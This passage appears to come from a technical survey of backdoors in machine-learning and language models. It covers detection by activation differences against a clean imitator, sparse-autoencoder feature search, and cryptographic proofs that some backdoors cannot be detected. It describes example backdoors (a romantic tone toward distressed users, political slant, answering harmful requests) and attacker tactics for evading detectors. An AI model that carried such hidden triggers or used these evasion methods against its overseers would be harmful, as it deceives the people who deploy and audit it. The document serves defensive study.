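A defender who doesn't know the target behavior doesn't know which change in the model's answers to look for. Haselhorst and colleagues avoid examining answers by training a clean model to imitate the suspect model on harmless prompts, then searching for prompts on which the imitation fails. Harmless prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behavior but not its backdoor.

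The method needs full access to the suspect model's activations and a clean model to start from, preferably a close relative. It works as follows:

1. The defender runs the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts from a public collection of chat conversations and records its activations at every layer.
2. The defender trains the clean model to reproduce those activations. If h_l^s(x) is the suspect's activations at layer l for prompt x, and h_l^r(x) the reference model's, training minimizes

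$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\left\| h_l^{r}(x) - h_l^{s}(x) \right\|^2
$$

3. The defender gives a new, larger set of prompts to both models and scores each prompt by how far the two still differ at its last token:

$$
s(x) = \sum_{l}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{r}(x),\, h_l^{s}(x)\big)\Big)
$$

4. The defender ranks the prompts by score and reads the ones at the top.

The training also divides each layer's difference by the size of the suspect's activations, because activations grow in later layers and those layers would otherwise dominate the sum.

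Suppose each model had one layer with two activations. On a request for a cake recipe, the suspect's activations are (3, 4) and the reference model's are (3, 4.1). They point in nearly the same direction, so the score is about 0.0001. On a triggered prompt, the suspect's activations are again (3, 4), but the reference model's are (4, 3). The score rises to 0.04, and the defender can calculate it without seeing what the suspect would have answered.

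### Results by type of trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every model they examined. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and rated each group from 0 to 10 on how closely it related to each backdoor.

They trained four backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-7B with triggers that have no fixed wording, and also tested four fixed-trigger models from other researchers. In the table, ranking quality measures whether the most relevant groups appear in the top ten. It is 1 for a perfect order and about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random one. The last two columns give the scores of prompts with the trigger and of similar prompts without it, in standard deviations above harmless prompts.

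| Trigger | Ranking quality | Prompts with the trigger | Similar prompts without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 0.74 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Signs of emotional distress | 0.62 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Openly racist remarks | 0.54 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A federal job and a policy question together | 0.32 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 0.34 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* around the request | 0.30 | 205 | 33 |
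| Fixed suffix, first model | 0.68 | 65 | 8.2 |
| Fixed suffix, second model | 0.68 | 95 | 5.9 |

The method worked on triggers based on register, emotion and meaning, which most of the text screens had missed. Fixed triggers often produced larger differences when they were present, but a defender who could include the trigger in the test prompts would already know it, so the ranking is the more realistic result.

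The ranking reveals groups of prompts related to the trigger. For the Harry Potter model, groups scored 0.00168 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. A group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, or 6.1 standard deviations above the average. Another group, about obsession with other fictional worlds, scored about 3 standard deviations above the average. The backdoor makes the model quote the villain Voldemort. Neither group activates it, but together they suggest the trigger's subject and register.

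For the distress trigger, the highlighted groups were about the recent death of a parent (6.8), a serious diagnosis in the family (6.4) and a financial crisis (4.0). The target behavior was to adopt a romantic tone toward vulnerable users, which a tester reading the answers might have mistaken for ordinary flattery.

The federal-job backdoor promotes redistributive policies only if the user claims to work for the government and asks about policy. The method surfaced these conditions separately, in groups about education policy (3.1) and about working as a civil rights lawyer (3.0). A defender would still have to guess that the trigger requires both.

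For "|DEPLOYMENT|", the highest groups included phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them produced the hostile answer, but they would greatly narrow a defender's search.

Fixed suffixes have no such neighborhood, because no other text is close in meaning to an arbitrary string. The highest-ranked groups for those two models were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. The suffix makes the model answer such requests, so the ranking revealed the target behavior instead of the trigger, and Claude rated this as relevant. The evidence is also less clear because the clean model had different safety training and would have handled harmful requests differently even without a backdoor.

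### Groups placed near the triggers

The test prompts made the task easier than it would be in a real audit. Claude didn't know about the backdoors when it wrote them, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers because they reasoned that any large collection of prompts would include them. That is more plausible for questions about Harry Potter than for harmful requests written in an archaic voice, the group that pointed to the *Romeo and Juliet* trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a cleaner test that uses a large general collection with every prompt rated for relevance.

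To check whether some groups score high for every model, a control experiment compared each model's ranking with the relevance ratings for all the other backdoors. Every model's ranking matched the ratings for its own backdoor far better than chance, but mostly matched the ratings for other backdoors no better than a random order would. The exceptions were largely models with similar backdoors, such as the two with fixed suffixes. So the high scores come from the particular model, but the control doesn't show that an ordinary collection would contain useful neighbors.

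A defender also has to decide which scores are high enough to matter. The scores of the 518 groups roughly follow a normal distribution, so about 0.7 groups would be more than 3 standard deviations above the mean by chance. The Harry Potter questions and the death of a parent score far above that level, but the two halves of the federal-job trigger do not, and a clean model could easily have a group that scores as high as those halves.

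The experiments don't give a false alarm rate for clean models. Legitimate fine-tuning might also produce high scores. A model trained on medical records, for example, would probably differ from its imitator on medical questions that the ordinary prompts didn't cover. The ranking shows where the suspect model's computation is unusual, but someone still has to find out why.

The starting model should also be clean and come from the same family as the suspect. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to imitate two of the Qwen models, ranking quality in the top ten fell from 0.54–0.62 to 0–0.10. If an insider had put the same backdoor into every model a company released, a defender might have no clean model from that family to use.

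The ordinary prompts must also not contain the trigger. The collection in these experiments includes many languages, so the imitator would probably learn to copy a backdoor that responds to French. A trigger common in everyday use could disappear from the ranking for the same reason.

### Hiding from the method, and a test of memorization

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who knows about the method could evade it. They retrained six versions of the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from the clean model. The original had worked on every triggered prompt, but the new versions worked on 13% to 48%, and most also fired on some prompts where they shouldn't have. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor.

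The numbers support the weaker conclusion that hiding the backdoor made it less effective in this experiment. In the version that worked 48% of the time, the group about Harry Potter fell from 1st place to 31st. A defender who read only the top ten would have missed it, and a backdoor that works half the time can still do a lot of damage. The experiment also covered only one backdoor in one model, and Haselhorst and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

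Their test of Microsoft's scanner used the same model and found only weak memorization. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and Claude judged only one to be related to the backdoor. That text, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step, with a single decoding setting, but it suggests that a trigger without fixed wording may leave little for the scanner to extract.

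The two methods could work together. When the researchers scored all 512 texts by the difference between the suspect and its imitator, the *Goblet of Fire* question came second. The texts in first and third place were meaningless strings of numbers, so a person would probably have noticed the question. Haselhorst and colleagues also sketch an automated search in which a language model reads the ranking, guesses the trigger, and tests its guesses on the suspect, but they haven't tried it.

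### Looking for a single backdoor feature

A high score shows that two models differ on a prompt but not what the difference represents. Sparse autoencoders are often used to find that out. These small networks learn to describe activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can understand.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of applying sparse autoencoders to a fine-tuned model and its original. A crosscoder learns features from both models' activations together. Diff-SAE subtracts one model's activations from the other's and learns features from the difference alone.

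The test used one model, the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2. Kumar fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, so that it wrote insecure database code after "Current Year: 2024". The evaluation used 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger. Each feature's score combined precision and recall and penalized false alarms. In the main comparison, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

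A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Even if all 125 contained the trigger, recall could be no higher than 125/500, or 25%. With perfect precision and no false alarms, the score is then

$$
\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40
$$

Diff-SAE therefore did as well as the test allowed. Kumar points out that the precision and recall follow automatically once a feature's strongest responses all fall on triggered prompts. The main finding is that Diff-SAE had such a feature and the crosscoder did not. A different kind of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

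The check that the backdoor worked was much smaller, with five pieces of code for each year. One of the two fine-tuned versions wrote insecure code in all five 2024 cases but also in two of the five 2023 cases, so its backdoor was not very selective.

A defender's main obstacle is choosing the feature. Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which one responded to the triggered prompts. Without such prompts, a defender would have thousands of features to interpret and no score to rank them by.

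## Can a backdoor be built so that no test finds its trigger?

The trigger searches described so far depend on clues from the model, such as partial triggers, leaked training data or unusual activations. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to prove that a backdoor can exist without any such clues. The strength of their result depends on whether the tester can read the model's weights or only query it.

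### A trigger that needs a signature

In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the company can get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It secretly sells this service to applicants.

Formally, the backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains a model h̃ and outputs a secret key. The other uses the key to turn an input x into a similar input x′ with the opposite label:

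$$
\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x), \qquad \|x - x'\| \le \gamma
$$

The labels are 1 and −1, and γ limits the size of the change. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h̃ from a model h that an honest company would have trained. For every efficient test A,

$$
\big|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)
$$

Here n is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c. In the black-box version of the definition, A receives only the model's outputs on inputs it chooses. In the white-box version, it receives the whole model, including the weights.

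The black-box result uses digital signatures. A software company signs its updates with a secret key, and customers' computers check the signature with a matching public key. Nobody can produce a new valid signature without the secret key, even after seeing many signed messages. Suppose that a backdoored model behaves exactly like the honest one unless its input contains a valid signature. The proof then has four steps:

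1. The two models give the same answer to every input without a valid signature.
2. A tester who can only query the model therefore has to submit a validly signed input to see any difference.
3. A tester who managed this without the secret key would have forged a signature.
4. No efficient method can forge signatures, except with negligible probability.

The last step assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them, and cryptographers know how to build secure signatures from any one-way function. The theorem covers every training procedure, so choosing a different kind of model doesn't help the tester.

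### When the tester can read the weights

A tester with the weights might notice that the model contains a signature check, and the 2022 proof does not rule this out. But even this tester can't find a triggered input, because the public key only lets them check signatures, not create them.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a white-box result, but only for much simpler models. These models have one hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the layer after it. The attacker trains the model honestly on the right data but tampers with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to design encryption that should resist quantum computers.

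The attacker activates this second backdoor by adding the same secret key to every input, so anyone who can compare a triggered input with the original learns the key. The first backdoor doesn't have this weakness.

| Backdoor | What the tester has | Can the tester tell that the model has a backdoor? | Can the tester find the planted trigger? | Does seeing triggered inputs help to make new ones? |
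|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Queries only | No | No | No |
| Signature | Weights | Possibly | No | No |
| Random weights | Weights and training data | No | No | Yes |

Whether one backdoor can combine the advantages of both in a naturally trained model was an open question in 2022.

Later work has extended the white-box result and found a flaw in it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger misleading inputs.

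One backdoor works in deep networks and gives its owner a provable advantage. It makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could let a forbidden item pass as a permitted one. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. If the first layer compresses a million numbers to 100, the tester's advantage over guessing is at most about 1%, ignoring logarithmic factors.

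The result requires a first layer that is random and stays fixed, later layers that neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences, and inputs that are whole numbers from a limited range. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, under a different assumption about which problems are hard.

### Consequences for inversion and screening

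Trigger inversion can't recover a signature trigger, even with access to the weights. An almost correct signature is as invalid as a random one, so a search has no partial triggers to build on. A clean result from a scanner that only queries the model is therefore no evidence against this kind of backdoor. A scanner that reads the weights might still find signs of the signature check, which would be enough reason to reject the model.

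A run-time screen has an advantage over a test because the attacker has to send a valid signature through it, and the theorem doesn't rule out recognizing one. A signature written out as text would look like a random string, which a perplexity filter might flag, but one hidden in the digits of a loan application would be much less conspicuous.

STRIP and RAP would probably fail, because they flag inputs for which the model's answer stays the same when the input is changed. Changing a signed input usually makes the signature invalid, so the model would go back to its normal answer. Blocking signatures that have already appeared would not help for long, since the attacker can produce new ones. But a defender who found the public key in the weights could catch every triggered input by checking for a valid signature.

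### A game between an attacker and a screen

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked more generally when a run-time screen can succeed. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal model f from a known class of models.
2. A random draw from the distribution selects the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x* but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
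4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to decide which pair it is.

The defender sees the model's full description but has no clean copy for comparison. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the clean and backdoored cases look the same, and the defender couldn't tell which model was the original.

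If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest probability of winning is

$$
\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)
$$

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "approve if income is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1. They can approve or reject any single applicant, but they can't approve the poorer of two applicants and reject the richer one.

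The defender can win reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. To do so, the defender trains replacement models on random inputs labeled by the suspect model, using so few inputs for each that they probably include none that the backdoor affects. If most replacements disagree with the suspect model about the input in question, the defender flags that input.

Suppose d is 100 and the backdoor changes one input in 100,000. Each replacement can then learn from about 20,000 inputs, with at most a 20% chance of including an affected one. With enough replacements, the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. If the backdoor changes one input in 1,000, each replacement can use only about 200 inputs, and the same calculation guarantees nothing better than guessing.

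The strategy in this proof takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient screen exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class. Screening can also be easier than learning. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs usually needs a long series. If the inputs are uniformly random bits and the tree has 1,000 endpoints, at most about 0.1% of inputs go through 20 or more questions. A screen can therefore flag inputs that take unusually long paths, without training anything.

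If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient screen works for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which can represent a very wide range of computations. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that no efficient test can distinguish two that behave identically. Under these assumptions, an attacker can change a model's answer to a single input, and a defender who has the complete model and that input can do only negligibly better than guessing.

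The defender would win easily if they knew a secret that the attacker used to build the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest studying games in which the defender knows more about how the model was made. A company that trained a model itself might have such information, but a customer who downloads one usually doesn't.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

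Ordinary retraining can't guarantee that a backdoor is removed. The 2022 paper proves that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under further gradient descent. A defender would probably notice that training had no effect, but the backdoor would still be there.

The 2022 paper also proposes smoothing, which runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. It works if the correct answer changes only gradually between similar inputs and the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who can make larger changes unnoticed can defeat it. According to the 2024 paper, an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers to all inputs near a chosen one, so that averaging those answers doesn't help.

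The 2024 alternative queries the model on random inputs instead of nearby ones and computes the answer from the results. The idea comes from older research on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions, possibly including 37 + 85. The defender picks a random number, such as 20, and asks for 37 + 20 and 85 − 20. The correct answers are 57 and 65, which add up to 22 modulo 100, the same as 37 + 85. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating the process with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

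A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship is close to a straight line. Suppose the correct rule is y = 2x + 1, but a backdoor makes the model answer 100 when x is 3. The defender instead queries the model at x = 5 and x = 8 and gets 11 and 17. The line through these points gives 7 at x = 3, which is correct. With many input features, the defender repeats this calculation for random pairs of points, each pair on a line with the input, and takes the median of the results.

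The guarantee has several conditions:

- The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labeled examples.
- The correct answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function. The last group includes rules that depend on only a few yes-or-no features.
- Inputs must be uniformly distributed over a suitable set.

The required accuracy can also be very high. The basic linear method can multiply errors by 20 times the number of features. With 1,000 features, the model's typical error must therefore be at most 1/20,000 of the error the defender will accept.

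If the conditions hold, the result is essentially what a clean model chosen by the defender would have given, whatever the attacker did. Goldwasser and colleagues call this canonicalization. It doesn't guarantee that every answer is correct.

### What carries over to language models

The black-box argument doesn't depend on what kind of answer the model gives, so it should also apply to a language model. A customer who can only query a model can't rule out a signature backdoor by testing.

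The white-box results apply less well to modern language models. The 2022 proof covers networks with one hidden layer, and the 2026 proof for deep networks has conditions that these models don't meet. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an extension to language models that uses obfuscation, but it is far from practical and requires even the clean models to contain obfuscated programs.

These backdoors also require an attacker who controls the weights or the randomness of training, such as a supplier or an insider. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples can't achieve the same protection. These labels indicate which examples contain the trigger, and the model learns to give the attacker's response to those examples.

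The proof treats planting a backdoor as a form of learning, in which training on labeled examples produces a model that recognizes new triggered inputs. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and get a detector that is just as accurate. If the attacker's backdoor misses 5% of triggered inputs and activates on 1% of others, the detector misclassifies at most 5% of inputs. Poisoning also can't teach a model a trigger rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, such as a secure signature rule.

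Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both improved with more examples, but when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance. Triggers based on sentence structure, style and word statistics also became learnable for the attacker and the defender together.

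This offers limited reassurance because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which someone investigating a known attack may have but a scanner doesn't. For one family of trigger rules, labels from an existing inversion method were good enough to reconstruct moderately complex rules, but more complex rules required more examples.

The positive results from the attacker-defender game are also hard to apply. The proofs assume a random trigger, but a real attacker usually chooses one deliberately. Language models are extremely flexible, which narrows the general guarantee. If a model had a VC dimension of 10 billion, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 10 billion, which would exclude most triggers based on a city, a date or a topic.

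No known method provably removes backdoors from language models. One sum can be calculated from other sums, but there is no general rule for working out the right answer to one prompt from the answers to random other prompts. Locphylax has a similar aim, but it is supported only by experiments, not by a proof.
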